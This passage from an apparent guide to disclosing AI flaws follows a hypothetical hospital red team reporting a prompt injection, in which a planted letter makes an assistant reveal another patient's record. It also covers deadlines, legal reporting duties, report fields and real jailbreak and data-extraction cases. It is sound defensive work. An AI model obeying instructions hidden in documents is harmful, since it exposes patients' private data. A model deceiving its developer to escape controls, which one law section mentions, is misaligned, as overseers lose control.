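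Vendors raised similar concerns when Project Zero consulted them. They warned that an immediate cut to 30 days would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero's gradual schedule partly addresses these concerns. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' objection fair but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

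Finders also miss disclosure deadlines. VulnCheck found ten entries in Anthropic's public ledger that were past the company's 90-day deadline but still undisclosed, and another 168 that were due soon. In its November announcement, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the deadline. The extra time may protect users, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass may not hurry to meet the next.

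The evidence supports a short deadline for a small number of well-documented flaws, especially if the finder supplies a patch, but not sending a volunteer project 50 reports in one day and publishing them all a month later. Project Zero says that its policy assumes reports are reproducible and readable, and that vendors may reasonably treat poor ones differently.

### A serious flaw reported on 1 March 2027

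The hospital's assistant uses an open-source program to turn scanned letters into text. Suppose one of Anthropic's models finds a high-severity flaw in that program, a researcher confirms it, and Anthropic reports it to the maintainer on 1 March 2027. The table also shows the dates that would apply if Project Zero had reported the same flaw that day.

| Date | What happens if there is no patch |
|---|---|
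| 16 March | If the maintainer hasn't replied, Anthropic aims to refer the flaw to an outside coordinator. |
| 31 March | Anthropic's 30 days end, and it aims to share details publicly with defenders. |
| 14 April | Anthropic's deadline if it has granted a 14-day extension |
| 15 April | Anthropic's deadline if it has accepted a medium rating |
| 30 April | Project Zero's 60 days end, and it publishes the details. |
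| 30 May | The date under the 90-day deadline that both organisations used in 2026 |

If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 March, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders then and publish the full technical details on 19 April. Project Zero still publishes on 30 April. Under its old rule, it would also have published on 19 April, so the new policy gives users of this program 11 more days.

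If the patch comes on 29 April instead, Project Zero publishes the next day, when few users will have installed it. Anthropic shares details with defenders on 31 March and would normally publish the rest on 29 May.

If Anthropic finds evidence on 10 March that attackers are using the flaw, it aims for a patch or a way to block the attack within seven days. Its policy doesn't specify whether the seven days run from the original report or from the evidence. Seven days from the report would already have passed, so it makes more sense to count from the evidence. That gives a target of 17 March, or 24 March if the maintainer needs the one-week extension.

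A year later, the same maintainer will have less time before publication. If Project Zero reports a flaw on 1 March 2028, it will publish on 31 March 2028.

### Policies bind only the organisations that write them

Anthropic uses its deadlines to tell other people what it intends to do. The maintainer never agreed to them and doesn't break any rule by taking 40 days. Another finder can publish the same flaw on 5 March, and Project Zero has no reason to follow Anthropic's dates. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust its deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

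The hospital therefore has to choose its own dates for the planted letter. Weir sent the report on 23 February. Using Anthropic's intervals, he proposes escalating on 10 March if the vendor hasn't replied, and having Hale decide about publication on 25 March. Some AI flaws have no complete fix, so he doesn't promise to publish that day.

Two of the hospital's earlier decisions need to change. Hale's approval doesn't cover CERT/CC, so Weir asks her now for permission to contact it on 10 March, with a list of what he may send. Rao also has to extend the containment plan, which ends on 8 March. The vendor contract may contain its own notice period or confidentiality clause, and the hospital's lawyer should check for both before Weir gives the vendor any dates.

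Weir could also follow Project Zero and announce early that he has made a report. Since 2025, the team has publicly named the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of making a report (Willis, 2025). Project Zero thinks this gives attackers nothing useful, because all complex software has flaws. A hospital that names a small vendor's only product reveals more than a team that names Android, so Hale should treat such a notice as a separate release.

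### Legal deadlines that an approver cannot postpone

Some laws require a company to tell an authority about an attack or a serious incident, usually long before the disclosure deadline. Most of these reporting duties fall on the company that makes the product or model, not on the red team that found the flaw. They are separate from the health-data breach notices that the hospital may owe to patients and regulators.

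| Law | Who must report | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | The product's manufacturer | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for a severe security incident | The product's manufacturer | The same two bodies | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month after the details |
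| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | Generally 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
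| US medical device reporting | The device's manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| US medical device reporting | The hospital | The FDA and the manufacturer for a death, normally the manufacturer alone for a serious injury | 10 working days |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The reporting duties in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026, although most of the Act applies only from December 2027. They cover software and connected hardware sold in the EU, including products already on the market before the duties took effect.

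A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The hospital's authorised test doesn't meet that definition, so the planted letter alone creates no duty to report. If the hospital searches its old logs, finds a hostile letter from January and tells the vendor, the vendor's 24 hours to report could start when it reads the message. Weir should therefore clearly mark any evidence of an attack and phone the vendor as well.

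Suppose a manufacturer learns of an attack at 10 am on 8 March 2027. It must send the warning by 10 am on 9 March and the fuller notice by 10 am on 11 March. If it has a fix on 20 March, the final report is due by 3 April. The manufacturer can ask the national team to delay passing the information to other countries, for example because a coordinated disclosure is under way, but it can't use the embargo to delay its own report. It must also tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take.

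The Act may not cover the hospital's assistant. It generally doesn't cover online services that aren't part of a product, and it excludes medical devices that fall under the EU's device regulations. Manufacturers of those devices report serious incidents under the device regulations, normally within 15 days. Volunteers who write open-source software without selling it don't count as manufacturers under the Act, but a company that builds their code into its own product must report attacks on that product.

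### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems built on them. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the largest and most capable ones, have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice that many developers have signed allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

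The deadlines in the table come from Article 73 and apply to high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The reporting duty depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, so it probably won't apply to a flaw that a provider learns of in March 2027. A provider should still ask a lawyer, because the Act puts the reporting duty and the classification rules in different chapters.

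Once the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, a hospital that uses one must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the authority. Serious incidents include harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The exposure of patients' records could qualify even if nobody is physically harmed.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train frontier models, which the law defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

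The definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The planted letter meets none of these conditions. The hospital and its application vendor wouldn't have to report it anyway, because neither trained the model.

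Under the law, a frontier developer also can't forbid employees who work on these risks from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A red-team member there may therefore be free to make that report even after an approver has refused to release the finding.

### Connected medical devices in the United States

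The FDA rules apply only if the assistant is a medical device, which depends on what the software does and what the vendor says it is for. A tool that recommends a drug dose may meet the definition, but one that only retrieves and displays records may not.

A device manufacturer must report within 30 days any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. A vulnerability without any such event or malfunction doesn't trigger this report. If the manufacturer starts a correction to reduce a risk to health, it must generally report the correction within 10 working days.

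Under its 2016 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirement to report the correction of a dangerous vulnerability if nobody has died or suffered serious harm and the manufacturer belongs to an information-sharing group. To qualify, the manufacturer must also tell customers how to reduce the risk within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, and distribute a fix within 60 days. These deadlines are conditions for avoiding a report, so someone who finds a vulnerability can't use them to force publication.

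Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies when a manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise a new connected device. The manufacturer must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated disclosure. It must also release patches for critical flaws as soon as possible, but the law does not specify a number of days.

The hospital should write these duties into its release rules in advance. Its lawyer checks for recent amendments, decides whether a report is due and sends it to the authority. The lawyer tells Hale but doesn't wait for her permission, because a 24-hour deadline that starts on a Friday evening ends on Saturday. The report gives only the information the law requires, and only to the recipients the law requires, so Weir still needs Hale's approval to tell anybody else.

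## Reporting a flaw in a deployed AI system

Colin Weir sent the planted letter to the application vendor, but it isn't the only company that can fix the problem. A report that reaches the wrong company only creates another copy of the attack. Even the right company may have no channel for receiving it, or may reject it because its rules exclude that kind of flaw.

### Choosing the recipient

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its own users. The hospital, the application vendor and the model's developer can each fix part of the problem.

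The wrong record on the screen doesn't show whether the hospital, the vendor or the model's developer should act. The team can find out by changing one part of the system at a time and repeating the attack. If the attack stops when the hospital restricts the assistant to the patient whose file is open, the hospital can fix the problem itself. If the model follows the instructions in the letter even without the vendor's software around it, the team should tell the developer too.

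When the cause of a flaw is unclear, it is usually best to report it to the vendor first. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record an AI vulnerability working group's view that most problems arise in the applications that use models, rather than in the models. The vendor also knows which version of the model it uses and has a contract with the developer. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticize red teams for concentrating on models and overlooking the systems built around them. Reports can have the same fault. If Weir wrote only that "the model obeys planted text", the vendor could pass the problem to the developer and leave its record search unchanged.

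There are two main exceptions. A finder should go straight to the developer if the flaw appears in the developer's own chat service, or in unrelated products that use the same model. If the flaw is hurting people now, the deployer should hear first because it can switch off a feature in minutes.

### When to bring in a coordinator

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help if the vendor doesn't reply, the vendor and developer blame each other, or the flaw affects several companies. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's systems and lets finders stay anonymous. Its form has 13 required fields, so a finder should have the evidence ready before starting.

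Coordinators have trouble finding the right recipient too. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects and in components deep inside other software, where it may be unclear who is responsible. He also said that overloaded suppliers may struggle to confirm a finding in time.

*FLARE-AI*, a paper by Longpre and colleagues with two co-authors from CERT/CC, describes further difficulties in AI cases. A model's behaviour varies, so no clear line separates a system that an attacker has exploited from one that is working normally. Outsiders often can't see which version of a hosted model answered them, and may be unable to reproduce the flaw after the provider changes something. One flaw can also affect models from several developers, so the coordinator has many more parties to bring together.

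Coordination bodies consulted for the paper, including CERT/CC, wanted finders to state in their reports whether harm has already occurred and whether they have told anyone else. Both answers affect how quickly a coordinator has to act.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took 264 companies from product lists compiled by the research firm Gartner, then searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines for a way to report vulnerabilities to each company. They read every policy they found and traced changes up to August 2025.

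Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even a security email address, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too. Only 8% of model developers had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

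The study also counted which flaws the AI-specific policies accept. The percentages below are shares of the times a policy mentions each type of flaw, not shares of the 264 companies.

| Type of flaw | Mentions | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
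| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The three companies that accept jailbreaks are about 1% of the whole sample. Of the others, 96 have no reporting channel and 120 have one but don't mention AI vulnerabilities, so most don't explicitly forbid such reports. The counts are small enough that one changed policy could noticeably move a percentage. The paper also gives the hallucination figure as 17% in one place and 14% in another.

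A company's written policy doesn't show how it handles reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Policies also change quickly. More than 15 companies revised their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025, so a finder should read the current version.

The planted letter is a prompt injection, which some policies exclude. It also exposes one patient's data to someone who asked about a different patient, and no policy in the study excluded that. Weir should therefore open the report with the exposed record and explain the technique afterwards.

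Companies give several reasons for rejecting reports of AI flaws. Google says a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix may be impossible. Eight companies exclude flaws with no demonstrated effect on security, and five exclude flaws that nobody can reproduce consistently. A finder can answer the last two objections by demonstrating the flaw's effect on synthetic records and reporting how often the attack works.

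### Flaws that are not security problems

The missing drug allergy is harder to report to the right team. It involves no attacker, so a security team may classify it as a hallucination and close the report. Eight companies in the study, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI problems to a separate form or address and pay no reward for reports sent there. The hospital should send the allergy problem to both the vendor's security team and whoever handles patient safety there.

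Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents at companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage. This probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a quietly fixed vulnerability.

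In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a disclosure process that covers all kinds of flaws. Organisers tried the idea at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference in 2024. They told participants what a model was for and which tests were in scope, and asked for statistically valid reports. An independent panel settled disputes about whether something was a flaw. Ordinary vendor programmes rarely have such a panel, so the finder should state what the system was supposed to do and why the result conflicts with that.

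### What the report should contain

The product, version and steps to reproduce a flaw are often enough to identify it in ordinary software, but they may not be enough for an AI system. The developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* pointed out that people use Claude through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, and that it has several versions and modes. A report that gives only the name "Claude" could refer to any of these.

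This is the hospital's list for the planted letter:

| Item | Why the recipient needs it | Hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The provider may change the model without renaming the product. | Assistant version 6.2. The hospital doesn't know the model version and asks the vendor to confirm it. |
| Access route | The same model can behave differently in different products. | The vendor's assistant, in the hospital's test copy |
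| Settings | Extra reasoning time, memory, tools and randomness can change the answer. | Default settings, with record search and outside letters turned on |
| Date and time | The provider can work out what was running and find its logs. | 23 February 2027, 9.40 to 11.15 am, with the time zone |
| Session numbers | They identify the exact conversations. | A list of all 50 |
| Expected behaviour | A model's answer has no single correct form. | The assistant should show only the patient whose file is open. |
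| Success rate | One result may be a fluke. | 31 of 50, with a new session each time |
| What counts as success | Two testers may judge the same answer differently. | The second patient's record number appears in the answer. |
| Other models affected | Their developers may need a warning. | Not tested |
| Who else knows | It affects how urgent the fix is. | Nobody outside the hospital and its red-team firm |

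The "Not tested" entry matters because the vendor might assume that other products are safe if Weir left the line blank. If the team later gets permission to test those products, it should report the exact versions.

Some evidence doesn't belong in a report. If a model produces sexual images of children, the tester may commit a crime by keeping or sending them, even as proof. *FLARE-AI* reviewed 12 reporting systems and found only one that gives guidance on this. The tester should follow the instructions of the authority that handles such material and send the developer a report without the images.

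### Why one successful attempt says little

If Ruth Tovey tries a letter once and it works, her observed success rate is 100%, but the true rate could be almost anything. Even a letter that works only one time in 20 could succeed on the first try.

The table gives the range of true rates that fits each result, as a 95% confidence interval. The intervals assume that the attempts are independent and that the system does not change between them.

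| Result | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 31 of 50 | 62% | 47% to 75% |

The result is even weaker if the tester tried many letters and reported only the one that worked. If Tovey wrote 20 letters that each had a 5% chance of working and tried each once, she would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Owen Pike avoided this problem by choosing one letter before running 50 new attempts with it.

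The live test can't give a useful rate either. The testers had to stop at the 11th attempt, when two real records appeared, so the number of attempts depended on the result. Weir should report what happened in the live test and calculate the rate from the 50 attempts in the test copy.

A flaw can do harm even if attacks that exploit it rarely succeed. If a letter works one time in 100, an attacker who gets 100 copies into patients' files has a 63% chance of at least one success. The low rate also means that the vendor has to test its fix many times. The letter would have to fail about 300 times in a row for the vendor to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%.

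### One form for several recipients

A finder who wants to warn three developers may have to fill in three different forms. To find out why this is so awkward, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five problems:

- Researchers often don't know that a channel exists or what happens to a report after they send it.
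- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways.
- They ask for different information, from seven fields on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from the security organisation MITRE. Most leave out details that would help the recipient decide what to do first.
- Recipients rarely pass reports to other affected companies, and there is no common format for doing so.
- Few give guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

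FLARE-AI is an open-source form that anyone can use to report any AI flaw. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

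The finder can download the finished report and send it privately, or let FLARE-AI send it. If the finder names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to that model's developer and to relevant coordinators and incident databases. It then sends the same report to the chosen recipients, by email or directly into their systems, in a format their software can read.

This would save Weir time, but it would also let him make several releases with one click. Frances Hale approved two people at the vendor. If Weir left a public incident database on the suggested list, attackers could see the planted lines before the vendor had read them. He should download the file, remove what each recipient doesn't need, and get each recipient approved before sending it.

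The authors built FLARE-AI, so they have a stake in it. Some of them work at CERT/CC, Google and Hugging Face, which receive reports or have helped develop the form. In their comparison, FLARE-AI collects 22 kinds of information, more than any of the 12 existing systems, but they chose which kinds to count.

Security researchers tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. These tests are useful evidence about the form's design, but the authors have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports, faster fixes or better coordination. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

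### Legal protection for researchers

The hospital's testers have written permission for their work, but an independent researcher usually has only the company's published terms, which may forbid the tests that reveal a flaw. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Longpre's team withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check every case. In one public case, an artist repeatedly lost access to Midjourney's image generator while showing that it reproduced copyrighted work.

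*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that companies make two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and give up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith.

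The second promise was a technical safe harbour. Companies would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would explain any suspension and offer an appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who gets access, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers.

In return, researchers would have to test only systems the rules allow, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop and report it, as usual.

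The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic then reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher with an embarrassing finding could lose protection when it mattered most. The proposal aimed for a standard that a researcher could defend in court. In 2025, Longpre and Appel added that safe harbours should come with standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer.

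After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. Both percentages exclude the 96 companies that had no reporting channel.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes a more general offer, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that use HackerOne can choose to adopt it and display a banner on their profile. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. The article doesn't report how many companies have joined.

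**A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal charges.** In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for example, may not have found a security flaw. Making a model produce illegal content can also be a crime, whatever the tester intended.

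A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Suppose a programmer who is a patient at the hospital hides instructions in his own referral letter to see what happens. The model developer's safe harbour wouldn't give him permission to test the hospital's systems, and neither the developer nor the hospital could excuse him for reading another patient's record. He should report his suspicion without trying the attack.

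### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE identifier is a public reference number for a vulnerability, used so that people know they are discussing the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many software companies are authorities for their own products. A number shows that an authority has accepted the vulnerability as real, but not that it is serious or needs fixing first.

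No simple rule determines which AI flaws qualify for a CVE number. The Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, asked in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) said a survey of its AI working group on specific cases had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The group has since drafted a guide that covers prompt injection and model files that run hidden code when opened.

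The number of AI vulnerabilities on the CVE list depends on what counts as one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) counts only two CVE numbers related to machine learning. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates attacks on a model's behaviour from vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as flaws in the software that loads or runs models. Supply-chain flaws fit the CVE system easily because they affect a specific product and version and usually have a patch.

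There is a good case for giving the planted letter a number, because it affects a particular product, breaks a clear security rule and gives the vendor something to fix. The case is weaker for the model's general tendency to follow instructions in documents, which has no obvious boundary and may never be completely fixed. The missing allergy probably doesn't qualify, since an attacker can't exploit it.

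The vendor should normally request or assign the number. Hospitals could use it to ask whether their copy was affected and to search their logs for the right period. They wouldn't need it to find a patch, because the vendor updates the assistant on its own servers. Publishing the record makes the flaw public knowledge, so Hale has to approve the hospital's part in it.

AI companies that find flaws in other people's software may also assign CVE numbers under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial. A person must validate each finding, and the company must check for duplicates. If the supplier is a numbering authority, the AI company cannot assign the number. Otherwise, the company must tell the supplier that the supplier can choose an authority. After 72 hours, the company may assign a number and publish the record if no other authority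 has done so.

Three days is far shorter than any normal disclosure deadline. The pilot also requires a coordinated disclosure process and directs companies to minimise the exposure of unfixed flaws, so it makes sense to read the 72 hours as a rule about who assigns the number. An AI company that treated the 72 hours as permission to publish details would leave users exposed, so the final rules should make this distinction clearer.

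### The hospital's three reports

Weir writes a separate report for each organisation. The hospital's own report goes to Anil Rao, the chief information officer, who already knows about the finding:

> A letter in one patient's file can make the assistant show another patient's record. Please keep outside letters turned off. Then restrict the assistant to the record that the doctor has open, and let us repeat the attack in the test copy. The doctor's own access can stay the same.
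>
> Colin Weir, 23 February 2027

The vendor's report goes to Laura Finch under Hale's existing approval. Weir attaches the full list of test details and sends the letter separately to the engineer, Sam Orton:

> Your assistant can show a doctor the wrong patient's record. The doctor only has to ask for a summary of a file that contains a hostile letter. This happened in 31 of 50 attempts on version 6.2, using synthetic patients, and also on our live system on 22 February. Please stop the assistant from fetching any record except the open one. Please also confirm which model version you use and tell us who receives flaw reports at its developer. We have not tested other products. This report is for your company only.
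>
> Colin Weir, 23 February 2027

Finch replies on 26 February, so Weir no longer needs to escalate on 10 March. She names the model version and explains that Orton gave the letter and an invented patient file directly to the model, with a search tool that could return only invented records. The model requested the second patient's record in 38 of 50 attempts. The attack therefore works without the vendor's software, although the two success rates are too close to show whether that software makes it easier or harder.

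The developer now needs a report too. Finch offers to forward Weir's, but it carries the label AMBER+STRICT, which keeps it inside her company, and it contains details about the hospital that the developer doesn't need. Weir writes a shorter version. Hale approves it on 1 March, along with the planted letter, for one named person on the developer's security team:

> Your model follows instructions hidden in a document that a user asks it to summarise. In a test with invented medical records, it tried to fetch an unrelated patient's record in 38 of 50 attempts. The model version, settings, times and session numbers are attached, and the document follows in a separate encrypted message. The application vendor is working on its own fix. Please tell us whether you can reduce this behaviour, and whether other customers' products give the model similar access to records.
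>
> Colin Weir, 1 March 2027

The last question matters because the hospital doesn't know who else uses the model and has no permission to test their products. The developer can contact those customers without naming the hospital. If the developer refuses, or if the letter also works on other developers' models, Weir can ask Hale to approve a report to CERT/CC.

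## Deciding what to publish when an AI flaw cannot be fully fixed

Frances Hale has to decide on 25 March 2027 whether the hospital may publish its finding. By then, the vendor has limited the assistant to the record that the doctor has open. Owen Pike has repeated the attack 300 times on the new version, 6.3, without seeing a second patient's record. The model's developer has also trained the model to resist instructions hidden in documents, but in the vendor's test with invented records, the model still requests the second record in 9 of 50 attempts, down from 38. The developer doesn't expect to reach zero, and other companies' products use the same model.

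Hale can't use a rule such as "publish after the fix" to decide what to do, because the vendor has finished its fix and the developer may never finish its own.

### Why waiting for a fix may not work

A developer can often block one attack without removing the weakness behind it. The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes a vulnerability from an exploit, which is a particular attack that uses it. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised part of its training data, and the exploit was a simple prompt that researchers used to extract some of it. A filter could block that prompt, but the text would still be in the model, and another prompt might extract it. A company that calls a flaw "fixed" should therefore explain whether it removed the vulnerability or only blocked an exploit.

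A developer can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, so a flaw that disappears may come back later. Different hosts may also run different versions of a model. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a reporter's test of GPT-3.5 after the attack became public. OpenAI's service leaked no text, but the version on Microsoft's Azure cloud still produced random text. This was one informal test, and the reporter couldn't tell whether the text came from the training data. Anyone who publishes such a flaw should still state where and when the attack last worked.

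A developer can't recall copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded. It can train a better version, but it can't make anyone switch. An embargo gives people who run the old model time to add their own protections, but some copies will remain unsafe however long it lasts.

Other developers' models may share the flaw, and a test that finds they don't can go out of date. In the full paper on the ChatGPT attack, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported that it worked on no other production model they had tested. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reported triggering the same failure on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers did not try to extract any data.

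### What each publication choice gives away

| Choice | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail | Everything they need to reproduce the flaw, test a fix and look for past attacks | A working attack on every system that still has the flaw |
| Results without the working input | Proof of the problem, its success rate and advice on reducing it | A reason to look, and some idea where |
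| Delayed appendix | The results now and the working input later | The same, possibly before every system is safe |
| Private sharing among developers | The full attack, but only for companies in the group | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| No publication | Only what the finder reported privately | Nothing from the finder, though they may discover the flaw themselves |

Researchers haven't settled on one approach to publication. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, found that some researchers release their code openly and others place it under embargo. It recommends that they consider contacting developers before publishing, especially if an attack transfers to commercial models.

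Publishing full details is easiest to justify when attackers already have something similar. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the code for most jailbreaks is already public and that developers can use the prompts to train models to resist them. Its benchmark collects such prompts, though leading AI companies received them before the public did. Adding one more jailbreak to a large public collection creates little risk, but publishing the planted letter would create more because it attacks particular medical software and nobody has published anything like it.

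Many researchers publish their results but leave out part of the attack. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), on a jailbreak of GPT-5.4, includes its prompt templates but removes the harmful examples from them. OpenAI received the complete versions before publication. The paper also explains which features of the prompt matter and which models already resist it, which helps defenders. It argues that secrecy would achieve little because anyone who can write a prompt can run the attack. But an attack that is easy to run may still be hard to think of, and publication gives it to people who would never have thought of it.

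Removing harmful content also works only for some flaws. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) describes a public library of attack templates that contain no dangerous requests, but a hostile reader could add their own. The researchers had told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic about the attack on 21 January 2026. The planted letter contains no dangerous request for the hospital to remove, because its ordinary-looking sentences are the attack.

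A finder can instead give the working input to other researchers on request. *ADVERSA* (2026) does this with its jailbreak prompts. The researcher notified none of the three companies whose models the study tested, because the general techniques were already public. That is a good reason to publish the results, but the companies could still have used the exact prompts to test their defences. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) earlier took a similar approach after copying commercial models that turn text into numbers for search. The research team told Cohere and OpenAI more than a month before publication, withheld the copies and the training code, and offered access to researchers. But somebody has to check who is asking, and each shared copy can leak. At the hospital, each request would need its own release approval.

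If no patch is coming, the planned release date for a delayed appendix may arrive while the attack still works. The finder should instead tie release to an event, such as the developer retiring the model, and set a date for reviewing the decision so that people don't forget it. In the meantime, the finder can publish a hash of the appendix, as Anthropic does for findings it hasn't yet disclosed.

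### Four cases compared

The ChatGPT attack is the oldest of these cases. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered some of the numbers inside commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw that let outsiders steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The newest case, described in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), is a jailbreak that uses coded text.

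| Case | Contact with the company | Publication | What the finders held back | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT training data | Told OpenAI on 30 August 2023, after extracting data | 28 November 2023 | Nothing essential to the attack | The attack stopped working on OpenAI's service, but memorisation remained |
| Part of a production model | Got OpenAI's permission before extraction | March 2024 | The size of the GPT-3.5 models | OpenAI and Google made the attack harder or costlier |
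| EchoLeak | Told Microsoft in January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Nothing essential to the attack | Microsoft fixed Copilot, but similar products may have the same weakness |
| Coded-text jailbreak | Told Anthropic in April and May 2026, and also told OpenAI | September 2026 | Findings, while companies worked on a fix | The researchers call such flaws complex to fix |

### The ChatGPT training data

Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 passages that ChatGPT had copied word for word from its training data. Some contained personal information, and the researchers identified dozens of people. They first noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else, but only understood it on 31 July, when they matched the output to a public dataset.

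In early August, other people found the same trick and posted about it without realising that the output was training data. By the time OpenAI received the report, the embargo could keep secret only the fact that the output was training data. This was still useful because knowing that fact would have given attackers a reason to use the trick.

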